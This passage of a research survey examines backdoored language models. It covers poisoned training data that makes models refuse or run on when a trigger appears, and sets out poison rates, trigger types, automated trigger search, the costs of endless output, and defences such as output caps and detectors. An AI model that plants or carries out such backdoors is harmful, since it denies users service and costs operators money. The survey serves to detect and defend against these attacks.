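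They also found that poisoning hardly changed the models' scores on standard benchmarks, but this is weaker evidence of stealth than it appears. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the clean 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 25.39% and the model trained on data with 10% AutoPoison refusals scored 25.36%. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%, and the clean model's score had little room to fall. Multiple-choice tests can also miss refusals because researchers often score them by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options, so a model could refuse half of its users' questions and still get the same score.

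AutoPoison's over-refusal attack has no trigger. The researchers picked the instructions to poison at random from the dataset, so no word or subject determines which questions the trained model refuses. The model over-refuses in general, and a developer could find this by asking a few dozen ordinary questions.

### Tying the refusal to a trigger

*TUBA* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combined AutoPoison's refusals with a trigger and tested whether the backdoor spreads between languages. The researchers fine-tuned BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples in each of twelve languages. They poisoned 20% of the examples in one language, which was 1,000 of the 60,000 examples overall. In each poisoned example, they placed the trigger, an innocuous sentence, after the instruction and used GPT-3.5-turbo to write a refusal with a plausible explanation. In the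 tests, they translated the trigger into the language of each request.

In one version, every refusal was in English, whatever the language of the request. Poisoning any one of six languages then gave an attack success rate above 40% on English requests. When the researchers poisoned Spanish and Indonesian together, the rate exceeded 80% in English, French, Portuguese, Russian, Vietnamese and Chinese, although none of the examples in those languages were poisoned.

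In the other version, the model had to refuse in the user's own language. Poisoning two languages still gave rates above 85% in English, Portuguese, Vietnamese and Chinese, but the backdoor spread to fewer languages. This task is harder because the model has to refuse in a language in which it has seen no poisoned refusals. It is also more useful to an attacker, since a user who asks a question in Vietnamese and gets an apology in English has reason to be suspicious.

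A developer who reviews only the English training examples could therefore find nothing wrong and still release a model that refuses English requests containing the trigger. He et al. point out that existing filters work less well for languages with less data, so poison in those languages is more likely to get through. Their check on normal behaviour has the same weakness as the one for AutoPoison. They used four benchmarks in which the model classifies sentences or chooses between given answers, and these provide little evidence about whether the model refuses open questions when the trigger is absent.

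The refusal task in *BackdoorLLM* is simpler, because the model only has to return one predefined refusal whenever the trigger is present. Li, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models with five types of trigger, using a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table gives the percentage of triggered requests that the models refused. The names in brackets are the attacks that the triggers come from.

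| Trigger | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unusual word (BadNets) | 94.5 | 91.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| A topic (VPI) | 99.0 | 90.9 | 93.4 | 92.4 |
| A note of the current year (Sleeper) | 54.9 | 93.3 | 45.2 | 58.3 |
| Several words (MTBA) | 89.9 | 92.7 | 90.6 | 95.9 |
| Several words spread over the prompt (CTBA) | 82.2 | 82.2 | 89.6 | 87.8 |
| Trigger shown to an unmodified model (average) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

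Without the trigger, the backdoored models refused between 0% and 3.5% of requests. The benchmark lists an average of 92.1% for the backdoored LLaMA-2-7B, but the model's five results average 84.1%.

The note of the current year was much less reliable than the other triggers in three of the models. It also worked poorly in the benchmark's sentiment-steering task. Li, Huang and colleagues suspect that numbers such as a year are not distinctive enough in meaning for a model to link them to a behaviour, but that does not explain why the note worked 93% of the time in LLaMA-2-13B. The benchmark reports one figure for each combination, so some of the difference could be chance variation between training runs.

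Across the twenty combinations of model and trigger, the average success rate was 85% for refusal and 48% for sentiment steering. In both tasks the backdoored model learns to return a fixed sentence, which for sentiment steering is an insult. Refusal probably succeeded more often because chat models have already been trained to refuse some requests and to avoid insulting people. A refusal backdoor only has to link an existing behaviour to a new trigger, much as the backdoor for long summaries linked a trigger to a style the model had already learned.

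In the benchmark's refusal data, 500 of the 1,000 examples are poisoned, so only a model publisher could easily repeat this experiment unchanged. The poisoned share in *TUBA* was between 1.7% and 3.3%.

### A subject as the trigger

An attacker who wants a model to refuse questions about a subject needs a trigger that people can hardly avoid when they ask about it. *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for such triggers. An AI agent proposes a phrase that fits naturally into questions about a given topic and writes poisoned questions and answers around it. It then checks each pair, revises or discards the ones that sound forced, and starts the fine-tuning. A complete attack with 100 poisoned examples took about 21 minutes and cost roughly 30 cents.

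None of the three main experiments involved refusals. In one, the phrase "fast food" was the trigger and the model learned to recommend a particular restaurant chain. After training on 200 poisoned examples mixed with 1,000 clean ones, three open models named the chain in 94% to 96% of triggered answers. With only ten poisoned examples, they named it in 31% to 61%. When GPT-4 screened prompts for signs of poisoning, it flagged only 5% to 8% of the agent's prompts, but nearly all prompts that contained an unusual inserted word.

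The main table doesn't show how often an unpoisoned model names the chain, and the results for ten examples are hard to interpret without that comparison. The chain is one of the best known in the world, so an unpoisoned model would surely name it in some answers about fast food. Part of the 31% to 61% may therefore have nothing to do with the backdoor. A refusal backdoor with the same trigger would be easier to assess, because an unpoisoned model is unlikely to refuse a question about fast food.

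Refusals would probably work with topic triggers, since the one in *BackdoorLLM* succeeded more than 90% of the time in all four models. It is less clear how well an attacker could confine the refusals to the chosen topic. A backdoor meant to make a model refuse questions about one company might also make it refuse questions about competitors or the whole industry. These extra refusals would make testers more likely to notice a problem, but a success rate measured only on triggered requests would not include them.

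### What a proper test contains

*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) reports a fault in the data that *BackdoorLLM* supplies for its refusal task. Models trained on this data often gave the planted refusal when the trigger was absent, and the researchers trace this to harmful requests. The finding seems to contradict the benchmark's own figure of at most 3.5% for such refusals.

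The two findings are compatible if the benchmark's figure comes from harmless requests. The clean examples in the original data are ordinary requests with ordinary answers, which teach the model to answer harmless requests when the trigger is absent. They include no examples of how to refuse a harmful request. A chat model already tends to refuse those, and after training on 500 copies of the same refusal, it may use that wording even without the trigger.

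This fault matters, even though a model should refuse harmful requests anyway, because some of these refusals now come from the backdoor instead of the model's safety training. If a defender removes the backdoor, those refusals may disappear with it, and the removal will seem to have made the model less safe. Kim and colleagues wanted to measure this side effect, and they found refusal backdoors the hardest type for their method to remove.

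They therefore rebuilt the data to cover every combination of trigger and request. The new set has 3,000 examples, and the table shows the response the model should learn for each combination.

| | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger absent | Normal answer (1,500 examples) | Ordinary safety refusal (500 examples) |
| Trigger present | Planted refusal (500 examples) | The same ordinary safety refusal (500 examples) |

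The examples that combine a trigger with a harmful request were necessary because, without them, the model also gave the planted refusal to harmful requests that contained the trigger. These examples teach the model to give that refusal only to harmless requests.

A test of a suspect model needs requests of the same four kinds. Suppose that it refuses 90 out of 100 harmless requests with the trigger. If it also refuses 85 of them without the trigger, the trigger explains only five refusals and the model is simply over-refusing. With an unpoisoned model as the control, the effect of the backdoor is a difference between two differences:

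backdoor effect = (suspect model with trigger − suspect model without) − (clean model with trigger − clean model without)

The suspect model's refusal rates of 90% and 4% differ by 86 percentage points, and the clean model's rates of 6% and 2% differ by 4, so the effect is 82 points. Harmful requests need separate figures because a trigger that made the model refuse more harmless requests and fewer harmful ones could leave the overall refusal rate unchanged.

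The calculation assumes that the tester can delete the trigger without otherwise changing the request. This works for "copper lantern" in a question about eggs, but not when the trigger is a subject, because removing the company from a question about its pension fund changes what is being asked. The tester has to compare the question with the same one about a similar company. The two companies must also be about equally well known, or the model may lack the information about one of them. If a clean model of similar ability answers both questions, a lack of knowledge becomes an unlikely explanation for a refusal.

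Subjects also call for more questions than one might expect. If a model refuses one in ten harmless questions on a subject, the chance that twenty questions produce no refusal at all is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

With fifty questions, it falls to about 0.5%.

### Counting refusals

The simplest way to count refusals is to search the responses for a phrase. When the planted refusal is a single known sentence, as in *BackdoorLLM*, this method is precise and takes little compute. It becomes unreliable when the wording varies, as it does when an attacker uses AutoPoison.

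Shu and colleagues first kept only the responses that contained "as an AI", a phrase that appears in every refusal in their training data. They then asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether each remaining response was a refusal and whether it gave a reason. Searching for the phrase alone would have counted some answers as refusals. For example, one model's response to a request for hot-spring villages in Japan began with a disclaimer that as an AI language model it had no personal preferences, and then provided a list. A phrase search would also miss every refusal worded differently, so a filter based on one dataset's wording may work badly on other models.

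A language model can judge such cases better, but it has trouble with partial answers. When asked how aeroplanes fly, one poisoned model offered to give a general answer but didn't, then said that it could not provide a detailed one. GPT-3.5-turbo classed this as an informative refusal, which seems right. A response with two useful sentences before the same disclaimer would be harder to classify. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo's classifications largely matched their own, and they suggest a wider study with human judges to calibrate it.

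A more serious limitation is that the judge was given only the response, without the question. It could identify a refusal and a reason, but not whether the request was harmless or the reason made sense. "I do not have access to real-time information" is a good reply to a question about today's weather but a bad one to a question about the largest US state, and the judge would class both replies alike. To establish that a refusal is targeted, the judge also needs the question, and preferably a clean model's answer to it.

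Testing in several languages adds another source of error. He and colleagues used the same kind of judge but first ran all non-English responses through Google Translate, because they worried that the judge would understand other languages less well. Translating the responses makes the languages easier to compare, but a poor translation could turn a hesitant answer into a refusal or the reverse.

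Li, Li and colleagues also combined the two methods, but they did so to avoid counting garbled text as a success just because it included the restaurant chain's name. They searched each response for the name and asked a GPT model about unclear cases. Refusals need a similar safeguard, because a damaged model may return fragments of an apology without producing the plausible refusal that the attacker wanted.

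Using a phrase search and then a judge lowers the number of false alarms at the cost of missing more real refusals, because a refusal has to pass both steps. If the search catches 90% of refusals and the judge recognises 95% of those, the test finds

0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 86%

of them. A tester who is looking for an unknown backdoor would do better to send all the responses to the judge, or at least a random sample of those that the phrase search rejects.

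### Backdoor, policy or product feature

Even a perfect count of refusals does not show why a model refuses. Three assistants could give users the same refusal to harmless questions about a certain politician, each for a different reason. An attacker planted refusals in the first one's training data. The developer of the second trained it to avoid the subject, perhaps to comply with a local law. The third has no such training, but the company that offers it put a filter in front of the model.

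The filter is the easiest cause to identify if the weights are public, because an investigator can run the model without the company's filter and instructions. If the model then answers normally, the refusals came from the service. If it still refuses, the refusals come from the weights, and the cause is a planted backdoor, deliberate policy training or an accident. Training data can unintentionally link a subject with refusals, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their planted backdoors do not represent such naturally occurring associations.

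If the trigger has no connection to the refused request, the refusal is unlikely to come from a policy. For example, no sensible policy would forbid explaining how to boil an egg because the request mentions the Copper Lantern. When the trigger is a sensitive subject, the pattern of refusals is weaker evidence, because a backdoor can also affect many wordings and languages, and a policy can miss some. A backdoor planted in Spanish and Indonesian also worked in English and Chinese, and triggers can be natural phrases that belong to a subject. Policy training can leave gaps, so that a model refuses the usual wording of a request but answers a paraphrase.

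The reason a model gives for refusing also does not reliably show whether the refusal comes from a backdoor. An attacker can make poisoned refusals look like policy by having them cite a rule. A false claim of inability may be an ordinary error, since unpoisoned models sometimes misstate what they can do.

Records of how the developer made the model are much more informative. If earlier saved versions answer the questions and a later one refuses, the investigator knows which stage of training to examine. The data from that stage may contain refusals of harmless questions about the subject, and the developer may know who supplied them. If the developer commissioned them under a written policy, they are policy training. If they came from an outside contributor and nobody at the company can account for them, poisoning is the more likely explanation. Outsiders rarely have access to such records,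 so they may be unable to tell policy from poisoning even when they are certain that the model refuses.

The training method alone cannot distinguish an attack from an owner's choice, because model owners can use the same techniques as attackers. Shu and colleagues mention that an owner might use their method to put advertising into a model's answers. If an owner used it to suppress a subject without telling customers or users, the model would behave exactly like one that an outsider had backdoored. The owner would then be the attacker, like the provider that secretly lengthens its answers.

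Disclosing a refusal trigger changes how it should be assessed, even if it works the same way as a secret one. Suppose a vendor trains its model to refuse whenever a certain string appears, and publishes the string so that customers can test how their software handles refusals. The string meets every technical condition for a trigger, but customers know about it and can plan for it. It could still do harm if it appeared on a web page, as the website owner's gibberish trigger could, because an assistant that fetched the page would refuse the user's question unless the customer's software removed the string first.

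## What runaway generation costs and what length limits save

A refusal takes almost no computing time to generate, while an answer that runs to the output cap uses time that someone has to pay for and that other users cannot have. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software security risks, includes "unbounded consumption" in its 2025 top ten for applications built on language models. Liu, Wang and colleagues, who built the ReasoningBomb attack, say the category covers excessive use of a model that leads to denial of service, degraded service or financial loss. The name fits an endless-output backdoor better than a length backdoor, which adds a modest and finite amount of output.

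### Why output tokens cost more than input tokens

A model handles a request in two phases. In the prefill phase, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. In the decoding phase, it must generate the answer one token at a time. Both phases require a similar amount of arithmetic per token, but in decoding the hardware must read the model's weights from memory for each token it generates, whereas in prefill one read serves the whole prompt.

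Servers recover part of this loss by batching. At each step, they add one token to each of many users' answers, reading the weights once for the whole batch. Every request occupies a place in the batch until it ends. It also takes up memory, because the server keeps intermediate results for every token so far in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them.

Li and colleagues say the fivefold price of output tokens covers the time and energy needed to run the full model for each one, plus a share of the hardware cost. They say it also offsets discounts of up to 90% on prompts whose opening the server has already processed.

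The cache grows with every token, so a long answer holds more memory as well as holding it for longer. For a prompt of P tokens and an answer of n tokens, adding up the cached tokens over all the decoding steps gives

memory use over time ≈ n × P + n² / 2

With a 100-token prompt, a 130-token answer comes to about 21,000 units and a 16,384-token answer to about 136 million. The longer answer has 126 times as many tokens but takes up roughly 6,300 times as much memory over time. Models that compress the cache or drop old tokens from it reduce this figure. Liu, Wang and colleagues note that the time per token also rises with text length, because the server reads the cache at each step. Their analysis still assumes that cost is proportional to the number of tokens, which matches how providers bill but understates the burden of a very long answer.

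The effect on other users follows from a basic rule of queueing: the average number of open requests equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average duration. Suppose that ten requests arrive per second and each takes two seconds, so that 20 are open at any time. If 1% of them now run 126 times as long, the number becomes

9.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 252 = 45

More than half of the open requests are now runaway ones. Each decoding step involves more work, which slows every answer. Once the memory is full, new requests have to wait, even if their answers would be short.

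### One day's bill

Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At that price an answer of 130 tokens costs $0.0026 and one of 16,384 tokens costs $0.33. A service that answers a million requests a day, all of normal length, pays $2,600 for output. If 1% of the requests trigger an endless-output backdoor, the bill becomes

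990,000 × $0.0026 + 10,000 × $0.32768 ≈ $5,850

Prompts of 100 tokens would add $400 in either case. The table repeats the calculation for higher caps.

| Output cap in tokens | Cost of one answer that reaches it | Day's output bill with 1% triggered |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | $0.33 | $5,851 |
| 32,768 | $0.66 | $9,128 |
| 131,072 | $2.62 | $28,788 |
| 1,000,000 | $20.00 | $202,574 |

The last row is an upper bound. Opus 5.5 has a context window of one million tokens, which has to hold both the prompt and the answer, so no answer can be longer than that. A provider may set a much lower limit on answer length.

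If a fraction f of requests triggers the backdoor and each triggered answer is r times the normal length, the output bill grows by the factor

1 + f × (r − 1)

With r at 126, a trigger in 0.8% of requests is enough to double the bill. The factor by which the bill grows doesn't depend on the price per token. On Claude Haiku 5.5, which costs $0.50 per million output tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, the same attack would raise the bill from $65 to $146.

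A long answer can also add costs after it ends, because earlier answers in a conversation become part of the next prompt. An extra 16,384 tokens add about $0.066 in input costs to every later turn. If an agent makes fifty more calls with that text in its history, the text would add another $3.28, ten times the cost of the original answer. With Anthropic's discount for cached text, the fifty calls would cost about $0.16.

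Agents that get stuck without writing much are cheap by comparison. Anthropic charges $0.08 per hour of running time for agents it hosts. If the whole wait counted as running time, the command that kept Gao and colleagues' agent waiting for almost 28 hours would cost about $2.24, which would be a smaller loss than the work the agent did not do.

### Who pays

Under token billing, the customer who sends the request pays for the surplus tokens. That customer is often a company rather than the person typing. If the cooking assistant's owner buys tokens from a provider and charges users a fixed monthly fee, the owner pays for all the surplus and the users notice only the delay.

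When users have a flat subscription to the provider's own service, the provider pays for any extra text. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that people's politeness to ChatGPT had cost the company "tens of millions of dollars" in energy. A few extra words per request add up across ChatGPT's many requests.

A company that hosts the model itself has already bought or rented the hardware and does not pay per token, so runaway generation first slows the service. The added expense comes later, when the company orders more servers to handle the load.

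A provider that bills by the token earns money on every surplus token and may even profit while it has spare capacity. On a full server, however, a runaway answer delays short requests that would have earned more for the same use of memory. In the example above, the runaway answer brings in 126 times the output revenue of a normal one but takes up about 6,300 times as much memory over time, so the provider earns about a fiftieth as much for each unit of memory over time. Customers who receive unexplained bills or slow answers can also move to a competitor.

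Long reasoning has apparently overloaded a service without an attack. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that after the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 launched, heavy traffic and the large amount of computation needed for each answer exhausted the service's capacity and caused disruptions. Their source is a post on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which is weak evidence for the cause. There is no similar report for backdoors, and none of the published work discussed here measures money or service time lost to a denial-of-service backdoor in a live system.

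### Measurements on test servers

The best measurements of server load come from two attacks published in 2026, ReasoningBomb and Chatter Attack. Both are inference-time attacks on unaltered models, but their measurements are useful for studying backdoors because a server does much the same work for a 16,000-token answer whether a crafted prompt or a backdoor caused it.

ReasoningBomb's prompts averaged 60 tokens and drew an average of 17,096 tokens from the ten tested models, an amplification of 287 times. At Opus 5.5's prices, such a request would cost about $0.34, which the attacker would pay under token billing. The increase is smaller when compared with harder questions. ReasoningBomb's strongest set of prompts drew 18,759 tokens on average, 16 times as many as simple factual questions, 4.4 times as many as trick questions that need some reasoning, and 1.6 times as many as problems from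 the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

To estimate the effect on other users, Liu, Wang and colleagues simulated a server that handles one request at a time in order of arrival. They started with 100 simple questions and replaced up to 10% of them with attack prompts. The table shows the results at 10%.

| Output cap | Honest requests per minute, without and with attack | Reduction | Attack's share of computing time |
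|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 9.65, 6.90 | 28.5% | 27.4% |
| 8K | 8.69, 5.73 | 34.1% | 43.0% |
| 16K | 7.89, 4.36 | 44.7% | 57.2% |
| 32K | 8.52, 4.28 | 49.8% | 64.3% |

With the 32K cap, attack prompts took 20.7% of the computing time even when they made up only 1% of requests.

The last two columns should agree. When a server handles one request at a time, honest users lose exactly the time the attack takes, provided their own requests stay the same. The figures for the 32K cap imply that honest requests averaged 7.0 seconds without the attack and 5.0 seconds with it, so the questions that remained after the replacement were probably easier. With the original average, the reduction would have been about 56% instead of 49.8%. A server without batching exaggerates the harm, because every short request has to wait for the long one ahead of it.

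In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a server that batches requests. Their attack puts about 20 tokens in front of a question, chosen to make the model start its reasoning with a phrase of doubt and keep reconsidering. On school arithmetic problems, this made a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 write an average of 13,346 tokens instead of 424. They then ran that model on one GPU and sent it about 20 requests per minute, 10% of them attacks.

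The average number of requests running at once rose from 2.2 to 17.4, and the share of cache memory in use rose from 0.1% to 17.3%. The wait for the first token grew from 22 to 40 milliseconds, which no human user would notice. Generation speed fell from 78.8 to 60.3 tokens per second. A 500-token answer would therefore take about 8.3 seconds instead of 6.3, so honest users would have had slightly slower service but no outage.

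However, the server was nearly idle before the attack. Commercial operators try to keep their processors busy, and an eightfold increase in running requests would be much more serious on a machine already half full. When Miao and colleagues raised the share of attack requests towards 100%, the cache filled and the server could no longer process new requests efficiently.

### What an output cap bounds

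An output cap limits how much a single answer can cost. Answers triggered by an endless-output backdoor tend to run until they reach the cap, so the cap effectively sets their actual cost too. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, the day's bill in the earlier example would be $2,779 instead of $5,850.

Miao and colleagues tested a cap of 8,192 tokens and several other defences on their server, again with 10% attack requests.

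| Defence | Requests running | Cache memory in use | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 | 0.1% | 78.8 |
| Attack, no defence | 17.4 | 17.3% | 60.3 |
| Output cap of 8,192 tokens | 6.2 | 3.0% | 71.3 |
| Rate limit per user | 16.4 | 16.3% | 56.0 |
| Spending cap, one attacking account | 13.2 | 15.0% | 64.5 |
| Spending cap, many attacking accounts | 15.6 | 15.9% | 45.8 |
| Stopping suspicious answers early | 26.0 | 43.8% | 44.2 |
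| Repetition detector | 9.1 | 9.2% | 58.6 |
| Language model judging the reasoning | 6.2 | 5.9% | 67.5 |

The result for the cap is plausible because it agrees with the queueing rule. At 71.3 tokens per second, an 8,192-token answer takes 115 seconds. Two such requests per minute keep an average of 3.8 running, and the legitimate requests add about 2.2, for a total of 6.0.

Some of the other rows are harder to accept. Stopping answers early appears to make matters worse. Miao and colleagues attribute this to later attack requests taking up the freed capacity, but requests arrived at the same rate in every test, so ending some sooner should have lowered the number running at once. Each defence has only one set of figures, without a range, so small differences between rows probably mean little.

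A low cap can cut off responses to honest users with long tasks. Liu, Wang and colleagues consider caps of 4K or 8K tokens often impractical for reasoning models and say that providers frequently allow 16K to 32K. On the AIME problems, the full DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 18,136 tokens with no attack, Claude 4.5 wrote 9,591 and GPT-5 wrote 2,222. An 8,192-token cap would have cut off many of DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Since the answer comes after the reasoning, the user would have paid for thousands of tokens without receiving an answer.

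Miao and colleagues' tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, show why no single cap separates attacks from honest work.

| Task | Average tokens without attack | Average tokens with attack |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 240 | 2,860 |
| Office and professional work (GDPval) | 1,888 | 5,703 |
| Expert-level exam questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 3,267 | 10,577 |
| Computer tasks in a terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 5,980 | 15,316 |

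An answer to an arithmetic problem from a model under attack is less than half as long as a normal answer to a terminal task, so a cap that allows the second won't cut off the first. A cap works much better when the operator knows what the model is for. The cooking assistant could stop at 1,000 tokens and inconvenience almost nobody, while a general assistant has to allow the longest answers its users need.

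Asking the model to be concise is a softer limit. It cut Chatter Attack's output on school arithmetic from 13,346 tokens to 5,088, which is still 12 times the normal length.

### Budgets and rate limits

A spending cap limits an account's total cost over a period, and a rate limit restricts how fast the account can use the service. Neither did much in Miao and colleagues' test, because the attack could stay under both limits. The rate limit allowed each user 20 requests and 10,000 tokens per minute, but a single answer generated at 60 tokens per second uses only 3,600 tokens per minute. The spending cap allowed about 100,000 output tokens per account. Roughly 100 attack requests spread over 20 accounts is five per account, which uses 75,000 tokens if each answer has 15,000.

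When honest users trigger a backdoor, the surplus output comes from real customers, so blocking the accounts that produce it punishes the victims. A budget stops the spending but also stops the service, which is the result an attacker who wants an outage is after. At $20 per million tokens, a $5 budget pays for about 1,900 answers of normal length or 15 that run to 16,384 tokens. Once 15 customers have mentioned the Copper Lantern, the assistant is unavailable to everyone on that account until somebody raises the limit.

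Budgets can also interrupt legitimate work, though less abruptly than caps. In Anthropic's price example, an hour of coding with Opus 5.5 uses 15,000 output tokens, almost as many as one runaway answer, and costs $0.58 in total. A $5 budget would run out during the ninth such hour. Total spending doesn't show whether the tokens produced working code or one repeated sentence.

### What a repetition detector catches

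The repetition detector in Miao and colleagues' test flagged an answer if more than half of its four-token sequences were repeats, or if the compression program gzip could shrink it to less than a tenth of its size. Gzip replaces repeated passages with short references to earlier ones, so a sentence repeated until it fills 16,384 tokens would shrink to almost nothing.

This suits the simplest endless-output backdoors, which repeat a letter or a sentence. It would be less reliable against the endless lists and newly invented questions that some models produce after losing the ability to stop. It did little against Chatter Attack, whose reasoning repeats the same ideas in different words. The detector fired only ten times and led to three account bans of ten minutes each. Those bans took away at most 3% of the time available to the attacker's 20 accounts over the 50-minute test, so most of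 the drop in running requests, from 17.4 to 9.1, must have another cause, such as chance variation between runs.

When the detector runs matters as much as its accuracy. Miao and colleagues ran it on finished answers, after the server had already done the work. An operator could run the same check every few hundred tokens and stop a loop early. This would cause some false alarms, because legitimate output can also be repetitive. Examples include a long table with the same entry in most rows, a file of test data, and a contract with recurring clauses.

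A language model used as a detector can also look for unnecessary reasoning, but it has trouble telling it from useful reasoning. The judge in Miao and colleagues' test missed up to 65.6% of the attacked answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o read only the first 2,000 tokens of each answer, so that the server could still stop the answer in time. GPT-4o flagged 1.3% of the answers to one set of ReasoningBomb prompts and 1.1% of the answers to ordinary AIME problems, so it was useless for separating the two.

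### Seven times too long and under every limit

Li and colleagues' backdoor lengthened summaries of legal cases about sevenfold, from roughly 30 tokens to 200. An output cap of 8,192 tokens would not stop this, since it allows summaries 40 times longer. A repetition detector would not flag the long summaries either, because they are ordinary prose with new information in each sentence. Any cap low enough to stop them would also cut off detailed summaries that users had asked for.

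A budget is unlikely to help either. If 1% of answers from the service with a million daily requests grow from 130 tokens to 910, the output bill rises from $2,600 to $2,756. That 6% increase is easily within normal daily variation. If the trigger is a common request for brevity and appears in 20% of requests, the bill reaches $5,720, nearly as much as when 1% of answers ran to 16,384 tokens. The budget might then run out, but each answer would still look normal, and the operator could reasonably attribute the increase to more demanding users.

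A length limit could catch this inflation only if it varied with the request, for instance 100 tokens when someone asks for a short summary. That works for a product with a few fixed functions, where a "short summary" button can have its own limit. In free conversation, the operator needs a system that recognises all the ways people ask for brevity, and cannot rely on the backdoored model to do this.

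## Why these failures pass for ordinary faults

Models without a backdoor also produce nonsense, get stuck in loops, reason for too long and refuse harmless requests. Some of these faults are so common that a few extra cases attract no attention. When answers get longer, an operator who blames more demanding users will usually be right.

### How often clean models fail

Gibberish often comes from the software that runs a model rather than from its weights. That software calculates the probabilities, picks a token and keeps each user's cached results apart, and an error in any of these steps can make a sound model produce nonsense. In 2026, users of GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters in complex programming tasks. According to openclaweco's *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a second-hand summary of the company's account,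 engineers could not reproduce the fault under standard conditions. It appeared only when they simulated a heavily loaded service, in 3 to 5 of every 10,000 requests. The main cause was a timing error in how the server reused cache memory. A gibberish backdoor with a trigger in one of every 2,500 requests would produce garbled output about as often.

Loops are much more common, at least in small reasoning models. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* tested nine open models on AIME competition problems and counted an answer as looping if the same run of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs looped in 76% of its answers, and the 32-billion-parameter version did so in 37%. Looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures, which most developers recommend for this reason. At temperature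 zero, another small model looped on 51% of the hardest problems, compared with 13% of the easiest.

These rates do not describe a commercial assistant answering everyday questions. But *Circular Reasoning* found severe repetition in most of the reasoning models it tested, including closed ones, so a model running to its output cap on a hard problem is weak evidence of tampering. Users also tend to look for an engineering explanation. In the post *疑似思考链路太长* ("Chain of thought seems too long"), a user reports that the newer GLM-5.3-Flash easily falls into long reasoning and cannot stop, and guesses that the compression of one component is the cause. Nobody has confirmed the report or the guess.

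Overthinking is close to normal behaviour in reasoning models. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) cut off the reasoning of six open models at many points and had them answer 16 times from each point. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy first peaked, with a range of 41.1% to 74.4% across models. On the MATH-500 problems the figure was 78.8%, and the surplus reasoning lowered accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points.

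The overall percentage may be somewhat too high. The published formula counts a problem that the model never solves as 100% overthinking, because reasoning never raises the model's accuracy above its starting value of zero. This should matter less on MATH-500, where such models solve most problems. The models averaged 8,281 reasoning tokens, so the surplus is roughly 5,000 tokens per question, about as long as the shorter passage that the BadThink backdoor inserts.

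A drop in accuracy would not identify a length backdoor either. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) stopped models at every step of their reasoning on questions about images and found that many questions needed no reasoning at all. In 11% of multiple-choice cases and 24% of free-form ones, the model could have answered correctly at an earlier step but ended with a wrong answer. Some of the early correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but guessing is easier with multiple choice, so it cannot explain the higher free-form rate.

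The difficulty of a question does not reliably predict how long a clean model will reason. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which the length of reasoning often reflected how closely a problem resembled the training data. An odd phrase could therefore make a clean model reason for longer.

The rate of false refusals depends on which harmless requests are in the test. Safety training can make a model refuse an innocent question because it contains an alarming word, as in how to kill a frozen computer process. The near-zero rates of the unmodified models in the *BackdoorLLM* benchmark cannot serve as a baseline for a current assistant. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and a test set full of questions about medicines, locks and knives would probably produce a higher rate.

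### Faults that companies traced

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to answer ordinary questions with nonsense. Inquirer's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024) describes invented words and incomplete sentences. OpenAI's status log, *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), shows that the company announced an investigation at 11:40 p.m. UTC and said seven minutes later that it had identified the issue. OpenAI declared the service normal about seven and a half hours after the first notice, although Gizmodo put the end nine hours later than that. The company explained the cause the next night.

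An update that day had introduced a bug in the step that chooses tokens. Kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics processors, gave wrong results on certain hardware configurations. The model therefore picked slightly wrong numbers, which corresponded to words that made no sense together. OpenAI says it identified the cause, released a fix and confirmed that the problem was gone, but its explanation does not describe the tests. "Identified" may only have meant that engineers knew which update to suspect. A backdoor already seemed less likely because the nonsense began on the day of an update and affected many users at once.

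Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a harder case. On 5 August 2025, the company began mistakenly sending 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. In late August, engineers introduced two more bugs, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A routine change to how the company spread requests across its servers then increased the misrouting, which affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

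Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback and did not investigate until late August. It corrected the routing on 4 September, a month after the error began, and finished applying the fix on every platform on 18 September. On 12 September, 38 days after the first bug, Anthropic announced in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes.

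The best evidence concerned a bug in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular chip. To save time, Anthropic's servers used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. On Google's TPU chips, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools changed the behaviour. Engineers reduced the problem to a small program that gave correct results on ordinary processors, which showed that the fault was outside the model's weights.

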